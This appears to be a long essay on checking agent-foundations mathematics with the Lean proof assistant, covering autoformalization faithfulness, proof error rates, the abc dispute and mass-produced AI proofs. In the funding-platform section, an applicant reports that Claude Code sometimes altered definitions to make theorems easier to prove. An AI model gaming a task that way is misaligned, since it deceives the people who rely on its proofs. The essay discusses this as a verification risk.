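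When the formal and prose versions disagree, the prose may be wrong. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), a team formalized a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory. Their system found and repaired two side conditions in the published theorem statement and several mistakes in the intermediate error bounds. A checker should therefore ask for a list of every difference from the source, with a reason for each.

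### How often compiled statements are unfaithful

The most direct measurements come from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They took 227 statements from four open university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, and had AI systems translate them into Lean without proving them. They counted how many translations compiled and how many of those also passed a faithfulness check, which required a score of at least 9 out of 10 from each of two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

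To test this rule, three reviewers scored a random sample of translations from another system without seeing the models' grades. The rule agreed with the majority in 54 of 59 cases. When it was wrong, it mostly rejected translations that the reviewers considered faithful.

The results below are counts out of 227, worked out in places from the published percentages. Only GPT-5.2 graded the two newest models.

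| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected | Real errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

People reviewed all 67 of the agent's rejected translations, and a majority of the reviewers judged 54 of them unfaithful. At least 27% of the agent's compiled statements were therefore wrong (own arithmetic). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the other systems' translations. In an earlier trial on translations that people had already labelled, they missed about one error in six.

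Two of the agent's errors show how a wrong statement can look right. The first concerned a nonempty set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses. In ordinary mathematics, such a set must contain the identity matrix. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption without containing the identity. The three human reviewers scored this false statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

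The second concerned when an analytic function g has a logarithm. One condition is that g turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version introduced the loop but never used it, so the condition always held. The Lean statement therefore implied that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without its origin.

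Both statements are false, so nobody could have proved them. But the one-attempt systems also made errors that would get a certificate. Zhang and colleagues found tautologies, statements that were just `True`, and assumptions that made the theorem empty.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that could revise their statements after seeing Lean's error messages. With this feedback and no other tool, 203 of GPT-5.2's statements compiled, up from 54, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76, or from 17% to 37% of the compiled statements (own arithmetic). A model that keeps revising to remove the errors sometimes changes the theorem.

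The newest models did far better and made few real errors. In one of them, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a statement meant to count groups of a given size up to isomorphism, but because of how Lean selected a default multiplication, the statement compared every group with itself. The formula therefore gives 1 for groups of size 4, when the correct answer for commutative ones is 2.

These low error counts should be treated with some caution, because Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations, nobody reviewed the ones that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Low error rates also make an automatic judge less useful. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, the share of its rejections that are correct falls from 79% when the translator is wrong 30% of the time to 8% when the translator is wrong 1% of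 the time. Someone who uses a strong model to translate and an older one to judge will therefore spend most of their time on false alarms.

I would not apply this study's good results directly to the three formalisms. The study told the systems to translate without proving anything and to avoid inventing definitions. Natural latents, infradistributions and factored sets all require new definitions, and a model that also has to find a proof may choose definitions that make the proof easier.

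### The case for writing statements by hand

An applicant on the funding platform Manifund, a trained mathematician with some Lean experience, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally changed definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The applicant proposes to write definitions, theorem statements and conjectures in AI safety without AI assistance, and to leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Candidates for formalization include the work of Wentworth and Kosoy and older results from MIRI.

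For each result, the project would publish:

- a short article in ordinary mathematical language with only the definitions and the claim, plus notes on any differences from the source
- a Lean file that follows the article, with `sorry` in place of the proofs and a set of sanity-check lemmas
- where possible, a solution file with AI-written proofs, and the settings for running comparator on it

A reader could then check the article against the source and the Lean file against the article, and leave the proof to the computer. The sanity-check lemmas serve the same purpose as the small test cases above. The applicant might also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, but only if the lemmas specify it well enough. For example, if the lemmas required only that a divergence is never negative and is zero for identical distributions, a solver could define every divergence as zero.

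The argument for having people write the formal statements is that there are good tools for checking proofs but none as robust for checking translations into formal language. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, much of the protection against a careless or dishonest AI is lost. The applicant adds that the approach is worthwhile when statements are short compared with proofs. Lorell's theorem fits that description very well, but infra-Bayesian theorems fit it less well because a person would first have to write several layers of definitions. The applicant also concedes that theoretical AI safety is currently held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs.

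The minimum budget is $7,000, for two months at $3,500 a month, including $3,000 for salary and $200 for AI subscriptions. The maximum is $30,000, for six months at $5,000 a month. In July 2026 the page showed no bids and no progress report.

The applicant also suggests that a bounty organizer could publish a Lean challenge file and pay anyone whose solution passes comparator. Under this scheme, the April 2025 natural latents offer would have needed a definite inequality in place of the word "roughly", and Wentworth and Lorell would not have had to judge the entries. Another of the applicant's ideas is to test how well people spot deliberately misleading formal statements. The scores of 10, 5 and 2 for the matrix example suggest that the results might be discouraging.

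### What infra-Bayesianism would require

A search found no formalization of infra-Bayesianism in any proof assistant. Anyone who starts one can build on Mathlib, which had 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems in July 2026, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026).

Describing an agent that never stops acting requires probability distributions over infinite histories. A policy and an environment specify only the probability of each next action and observation, given the history so far. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, these probabilities determine exactly one distribution over infinite histories. Marion (2025) describes adding the theorem to Mathlib in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*.

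Much of the difficulty lay in stating the theorem. A textbook writes the distribution of the first n steps as κ₀ ⊗ κ₁ ⊗ … ⊗ κₙ₋₁, where each κ is the rule for one step. On paper, ((x, y), z) and (x, (y, z)) are the same history, but Lean gives them different types, so the chain has no meaning until someone fixes a grouping. Marion instead defined a family of rules η(a, b), each of which takes a history up to time a and returns a distribution over histories up to time b. If b is earlier than a, the rule cuts the history off at b. Applying η(a, b) and then η(b, c) gives the same result as applying η(a, c). This definition makes the theorem much easier to use in Lean, but a reader who compares it with a textbook has to work out that the two versions agree.

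The step-by-step rules are probability kernels, and Mathlib covers them well. Degenne's work on them is about 10,000 lines long and includes a theorem for splitting a joint distribution into the distribution of one variable and the conditional distribution of the other. Mathlib's coverage of information theory was less advanced when Degenne wrote in 2025. It had the definition of KL divergence but few of its properties, and entropy was still in a separate project.

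The duality theorem for infradistributions needs convex analysis. Its proof starts from a price list and collects every a-measure that assigns each gamble at least its listed price. It then shows that, for each gamble, some a-measure in this set assigns exactly the listed price. The proof separates a point from a convex set and turns the separating function into a measure. Mathlib has a standard theorem for each of these steps (Hahn–Banach separation and Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation), but a formalizer would still have to find or write the duality theorem itself. The *proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* also uses convergence of sets of distributions, for which Mathlib has the Hausdorff distance.

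A formalizer also has to choose the right version of the source. Someone who worked from an old copy of the 2020 posts, with the definition of convergence that Kosoy and Appel later deleted, could translate that copy perfectly and still formalize the wrong theory.

Starting with finitely many outcomes, as Aryal and colleagues did in their program, would be sensible because a measure is then a list of nonnegative numbers and most of the topology disappears. The update rule, which no referee is known to have checked, could be formalized early. The coin game from the first section would test it well, because a formal rule that left out the offset would guarantee 0 for both calls after heads, instead of 0.5 for calling tails and 0.25 for calling heads.

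Other projects suggest how much work the infinite case would take. Freer (2026), in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, reports about 43,500 lines of Lean for a classical result on infinite random sequences, written in a little under three months with heavy use of Claude and GPT models. The quantum complexity proof took 126,367 lines and weeks of supervised work by AI agents. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had thousands of agents translate 26 textbooks into 500,000 lines, and concluded that formalizing the core of graduate mathematics is now affordable. It therefore looks like one person with good tools could formalize the foundations of infra-Bayesianism in months. Few people know the theory well enough to say whether the definitions are right, so checking them would be the slow part.

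### What finite factored sets would require

Finite factored sets should be much easier. The worlds, factors and variables are all finite, probabilities are finite sums, and Mathlib has the polynomials in several variables that Garrabrant's proof of the fundamental theorem requires. I expect an experienced Lean user would need weeks to formalize the proof, but I searched for an existing formalization and found none.

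The definition of conditional history is the most likely to be stated incorrectly. Let E be a set of worlds, H a set of factors and X a variable. Given any two worlds s and t in E, we can form a new world by taking the factors in H from s and the rest from t. H is enough to compute X within E if the new world is always in E and X always has the same value there as in s. The conditional history of X given E is the smallest such H.

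The formal definition must require the new world to lie in E, in addition to requiring that the factors in H determine X. Take the binary digits again, with E = {00, 11}. Each digit determines itself, so without the first requirement the two digits would have separate histories and count as orthogonal, even though they are always equal within E and so completely dependent. The full definition avoids this, because combining the first digit of 00 with the second digit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. Dropping the requirement would make the fundamental theorem false and its proof would fail, but someone might still prove an easier lemma and be misled by it.

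A computer can also test the formal definition against Garrabrant's counts of factorizations. Four worlds allow 14 variables that sort them into at least two groups, and therefore 16,384 collections of such variables, few enough to check every one. Exactly 4 should be factorizations. If the definition also allowed the variable that puts every world in one group, the count would be 8 (own arithmetic).

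Such edge cases can be missed, as happened in a related theory, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame represents an agent by a table, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. Readers of one set of definitions and proofs found that two claims had the relation between two frames backwards. The corrected text still gives only the word "Trivial" as the proof of both claims.

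They also found a claim that failed for an agent with no options. The claim concerned an operation that moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. This operation turns an agent with no options into an agent with one option, because there is exactly one function from the empty set. A proof in Lean would have had to cover that case. Garrabrant fixed all three claims after readers pointed out the errors. Kumar's work on Cartesian frames in HOL, an older family of proof assistants, would be the obvious precedent for factored sets, but a search found no published code or description of it.

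### Who pays for the work

People seem to have done much of the Lean work on natural latents in their spare time, using AI subscriptions. One commenter had been trying to get models to prove Lorell's theorem to use up an allowance before its weekly reset.

Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026, works on a very different scale. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team, which ran the £30 million Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it with Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who left a tenured post. The founders want to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They plan to automate much of the research, and they list agent foundations among their interests.

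A person with a small formalization project can't count on Resolution for a grant, though. It is raising money for its own research, and its founders say only that they may explore passing some on to others. It is also unclear how much of its research will use Lean. Lorell described his own work with language models and Lean as roughly what Resolution is doing, but the launch announcement mentions using models for informal mathematics.

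Irving had earlier worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras to design a protocol in which two AI systems debate a claim in front of a judge with limited computing power. The *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the protocol's main version is correct, so at least one theorem from alignment research had a machine-checked proof before Lorell's.

All of this work depends on the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean and comparator. Miranda wrote in April 2026 that it was fighting to stay funded.

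## How much trust each kind of check supports

A search found no Lean proof of any theorem from infra-Bayesianism or finite factored sets, so for now anyone who uses one has to trust a few readers to have checked the proof. A simple probability model gives a rough idea of how much trust their checking supports. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this field.

### Readers who raise no objection

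Suppose a new proof is wrong with probability 0.2, an independent reader who works through it catches an error half the time, and nobody objects to a correct proof. A reader will find nothing wrong if the proof is right (probability 0.8) or if it is wrong and the reader misses the error (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). After one reader has found nothing, the chance that the proof is wrong is therefore 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Each further independent reader who finds nothing halves the odds that it is wrong.

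| Readers who found nothing | Risk if they are independent | Risk if the authors taught them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 9% |

The last column assumes that 40% of errors lie in ideas the readers learned from the authors, where none of them would think to look. Each reader catches five-sixths of the other errors, so one reader still finds half of all errors, as before (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). But a thousand such readers would still leave a risk of 9%, because they all miss the same mistakes. Adding one outside reader who catches half of those mistakes would reduce the risk to about 5% (own arithmetic).

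People with different teachers can still have the same blind spot. Two pairs of researchers computed violations of the resampling theorem, and both pairs at first blamed rounding errors.

The model counts only people who went through the whole proof. Someone who gives up after ten pages also raises no objection, but their silence is no evidence that the proof is correct. Readers who find a theory unconvincing also tend to leave without writing anything, while those who like it stay and become its experts, so the experts' agreement is partly a selection effect.

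Risk also accumulates when one result depends on others. If a theorem needs ten lemmas, and each still has a 3% chance of being wrong after three independent readers, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Getting that below 5% would take six readers per lemma, or 60 readings in all (own arithmetic).

This calculation assumes that the lemmas fail independently. If a single misunderstanding caused every failure, the lemmas would all fail together, and the risk could be as low as 3%. Either way, a short chain is an advantage. The central theorem about natural latents has a two-line proof, whereas the infra-Bayesian results about learning depend on several layers of definitions and lemmas.

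### How often published proofs are wrong

The 0.2 in the model is hard to replace with a measured number. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that little beyond anecdote is known about how often published proofs are wrong. In one anecdote, an unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* estimated that about half of published proofs were flawed. The estimate appears in a reader's comment under *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013), which cites a 1990 paper by Michael de Villiers, which in turn cites the editor. It is therefore third-hand, and nobody can check how the editor arrived at it.

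In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2019) went through 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman read the papers carefully, and by Lamport's count 28 of his reviews, a third, reported an error. Lamport defines an error as an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be correct, which excludes typos. Eleven of the reviews, or 13%, reported an incorrect result.

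Lamport published the count to correct what he had told audiences for years, that about a third of refereed papers contained incorrect theorems. He should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. Wrong proofs are much more common than false theorems, because a true statement can have a bad proof. In the natural latents episode, the resampling lemma was false, which made the proof of the larger theorem that Wentworth and Lorell derived from it wrong, but that theorem turned out to be true.

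The papers were all in ring theory, Bergman's own field. Whether a mistake counts as an error depends on what its author believed. Lamport counted the errors in the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found it reassuring that he got 17 both times. But the second time he classified a borderline case as no error to get the same total, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The count also leaves out any errors Bergman missed. If he caught only half of the errors, as the model's reader does, two-thirds of the papers had one.

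These papers were in print, and most had presumably passed peer review. *Mathematical Proofs in Practice* (Frans and Kosolosky, 2014) discusses why refereeing doesn't guarantee that a published proof is reliable, even though mathematicians often believe that proof leaves no room for error. The 20% assumed for a new, unrefereed forum proof is therefore not pessimistic.

Errors also spread in practice, as the ten-lemma calculation suggests. Two of the eight incorrect results in Bergman's first 51 reviews were wrong because they relied on other papers that he had found to be wrong. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors, and other errors that went unnoticed for many years.

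Mathematics works despite such error rates. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger's explanation is that nobody will ever use most papers to prove anything else, and that the results people use repeatedly are mostly lemmas with transparent proofs. Important results get more scrutiny, so they are more likely to be right.

Agent foundations has less of this protection. Its researchers build on their own newest results before many others have read them, so a result that later work depends on may get no more scrutiny than one that nothing depends on. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected to base nearly all their later work on a theorem they had just posted.

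### Numerical tests and Lean in the same model

Which check is best depends on whether one needs the proof or only the theorem. Suppose that 40% of wrong proofs have a false conclusion, close to Lamport's 11 out of 28, and that a good numerical search finds a violation of a false theorem 90% of the time. A search can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem. If none of the checks turns up a problem, the remaining risks are as follows (own arithmetic):

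| Check | Chance that the proof is wrong | Chance that the theorem is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| Three independent readers | 3% | 1.2% |
| Numerical search | 14% | 0.9% |
| Readers and search | 2% | 0.1% |

The search is about as useful as three careful readers to someone who only wants to apply an inequality. But adapting the argument to a new problem requires the readers, because a flawed step could fail in the new setting even if the original theorem is true.

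The 90% figure is generous because it assumes that the search includes very small probabilities and that people believe what it finds. If they dismiss half of the true violations as rounding errors, the chance that a theorem is false after a search reported as clean is about 5% rather than 0.9%. Many infra-Bayesian theorems also concern infinite sequences of actions and observations, which a program can test only in simplified cases.

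Checking a proof in Lean changes the estimated risk of error more than adding a reader does. Lean's kernel checks every lemma, so the risk no longer accumulates from one lemma to the next. Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. If the chance of a mismatch is 5%, and each independent reader has a 50% chance of noticing one, the risk falls to 2.6% after one reader finds nothing and to 0.7% after three find nothing. These readers need to check only the definitions and the final claim.

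### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is the best-known case of a proof written in a new formalism with very few readers. According to the conjecture, two numbers with many repeated prime factors, such as 324 = 2² × 3⁴, rarely add up to a third such number. In 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, published a proof based on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had spent 20 years developing alone. The proof is about 500 pages long and relies on another 500 pages of his earlier work. Scientific American's *$1 Million Will Go to the Mathematician Who Busts the ‘ABC Conjecture’* adds that the proofs often read simply, "The proof follows from the definition."

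In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a severe problem in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. They discussed it with him in Japan, but the three could not agree. Mochizuki claimed that his visitors were treating different objects as if they were the same. A revised version appeared in 2021 in a journal of which Mochizuki is editor in chief. Mathematicians often publish in journals they edit, provided they take no part in the review. Scholze still considered the proof incomplete, and most number theorists regard the conjecture as unproved.

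Mochizuki rejected Scholze and Stix's objection, and few others knew the theory well enough to decide who was right, whereas in the model an objection settles the matter. Wentworth and Lorell could run the counterexample to their lemma themselves and see that it violated the bound. Scholze and Stix had no comparable test to offer, because the dispute is about whether one may identify certain abstract objects with each other.

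Prize money has not removed this difficulty. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, founder of the Japanese media company DWANGO, offered $1 million for a peer-reviewed paper showing an inherent flaw in IUT. Scientific American reported that Kawakami, who is not a mathematician, would decide which paper qualified. He also offered $20,000 to $100,000 a year for ten years for papers that advance the theory, to be chosen by a group of IUT experts. The mathematician Fumiharu Kato estimated that fewer than 10 people in the world knew the theory well. With so few experts, it is hard to find a qualified judge who has not already taken a side.

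Kato now leads Project LANA, an attempt to check IUT in Lean. It brings together scholars from ZEN University in Japan, Utrecht University and the University of Alberta (ZEN University, *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA*, 2026). ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the group's July 2026 interim report. Many members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper follows from Theorem 3.11. They report that the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of volume are "tautologically equivalent", or how to match one of an algorithm's several possible outputs with the data its input determines.

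LANA has not decided whether this is a gap in the proof or in its members' understanding, and it has not yet put the disputed points into a form that can be translated into Lean. Mochizuki has started his own formalization with several colleagues. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) treats Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it, and presents skeletal code for the passage to Corollary 3.12. The skeleton can show what he thinks the steps are, but the kernel would need the complete proof to verify them. A complete proof with a faithful statement would end the dispute, but until someone produces one the disagreement can continue, because a failed formalization does not prove that the argument is wrong.

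Infra-Bayesianism shares some of IUT's risk factors, including new definitions, few authors and a small readership. But it is far easier to check, because its proofs use standard functional analysis and outsiders have already re-derived parts of it. Natural latents and finite factored sets are easier still, because anyone can write down a small example and test a claim on it.

### When proofs outnumber readers

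In October 2026 the shortage of readers became a problem for mathematics as a whole. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

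About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, which leaves about 216 families without one. If three readers spent 20 hours each on every one of these, the time Gillen and Harwood took to find the flaw in one proof, they would need about 13,000 hours in total, or more than six working years (own arithmetic). Many of the manuscripts are probably harder to read than a natural latents post. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

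Readers found errors immediately. The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

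In total, people found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within a few days. With so few readers, the true number could be far higher. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but was worried about the more than half that had no Lean proof.

The results with Lean proofs also need people to check that the formal statements match the original problems. Nobody had yet confirmed this when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days after it appeared.

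A related problem had already turned up in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code reflects a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean kernel checked only the proof in the code, and someone who reads the paper to learn the method is relying on an argument without that check.

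The same could easily happen in agent foundations. Language models can already produce theorems about natural latents faster than people can read them, and could presumably do the same for infradistributions. Someone who knows the theory would still have to check the definitions, and mathematicians who might have helped now have hundreds of more famous problems they could work on instead.

### What sparse checking implies

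Researchers disagree about how much these checks matter. One view is that nobody should build on a result that outsiders have not read. Nate Soares, who had pursued the same question about shared concepts at MIRI, gave this view some support in a critical review of Wentworth's earlier theorems. He had studied them at length, and once questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours. He complained that Wentworth would prove something modest, draw conclusions that the mathematics did not support, and then build on them enthusiastically. Soares thought this damaged trust, because when a researcher claims in English that a theorem supports an idea, others assume that the researcher could trace the idea back to the mathematics line by line.

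People seldom read a proof closely until they want to use it. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the resampling proof because they were trying to improve its constant. If everyone had waited for an independent check before working with the proof, the check might never have happened. A more practical rule than waiting would be to build on unchecked results but record exactly where each one is used. The flaw did not affect the theorems in the September 2025 natural latents paper because none of their proofs used the false lemma, which a reader could confirm in an afternoon.

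Others think that intuitions matter most, so a failed proof does little harm. The August 2025 theorem turned out to be true, as its authors had believed. One contributor to the 2026 proofs said they had used a great many tokens, though little of their own time, on a problem they didn't consider particularly important to the wider natural abstractions agenda. That agenda, which includes the work on natural latents, asks whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Soares thought it was easier to learn not to read too much into one's theorems than to acquire good research instincts. He believed Wentworth had those instincts, and on the whole he was enthusiastic about Wentworth's research directions.

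But the same intuitions favoured the resampling lemma, which was false. Before anyone checked, the lemma and the theorem seemed about equally plausible, so intuition could not have distinguished them. The failure also mattered because Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem. The contributor ranked this theorem below other work in the agenda, but could still think that the agenda needs correct proofs.

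Soares considered whether Wentworth had intended his theorems only as suggestive, alongside beliefs he held for other reasons. Wentworth read a draft of the review and rejected that interpretation. An author who presents mathematics as support for a claim can't dismiss it as merely suggestive when the proof fails.

A third position is that correctness matters less than whether the definitions describe real agents. Soares's main objection was of this kind, because he did not particularly doubt that the theorem he was discussing was true. The theorem concerns an infinite collection of variables and the information that survives if one keeps redrawing each variable given all the others. Once one knows this information, anything else about the variables becomes irrelevant to those far enough along any list of them. Soares wanted to know what this implied about ordinary objects such as windows,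 and complained that "There are only finitely many windows!"

A limit sets no bound at any finite point. Hypothetically, the information could stay at 1 bit for the first trillion variables and only then begin to fall. This would satisfy the theorem, but the theorem would be no help with a city with a million windows. Soares built an infinite example in which the information in the limit differed from the limit of the information in finite approximations. He could not get a finite version from Wentworth or construct one himself.

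Soares had a different objection to a second theorem, which assumes that a small summary captures everything a large set of observations reveals about some hidden quantity, in the way that an average and a spread can summarize a survey of heights. The theorem then derives the mathematical form of the distribution. Soares replied that the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

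No proof-checker would have reported either problem, since both theorems could be valid despite them. The later theory of natural latents does better on the first problem because its bounds hold for finitely many variables with stated errors. But tightening the constant C would not show whether windows, trees or human values have good natural latents.

Checking the mathematics is one of the main ways to find out whether a definition is any good. Soares found the problem with the infinite theorem by trying to construct small examples, which is also how people test proofs. Wentworth and Lorell began to question their use of KL divergence, a choice about the definition, because the resampling proof failed. Someone who is wrong about what a definition implies will also compare the wrong consequences with real agents.
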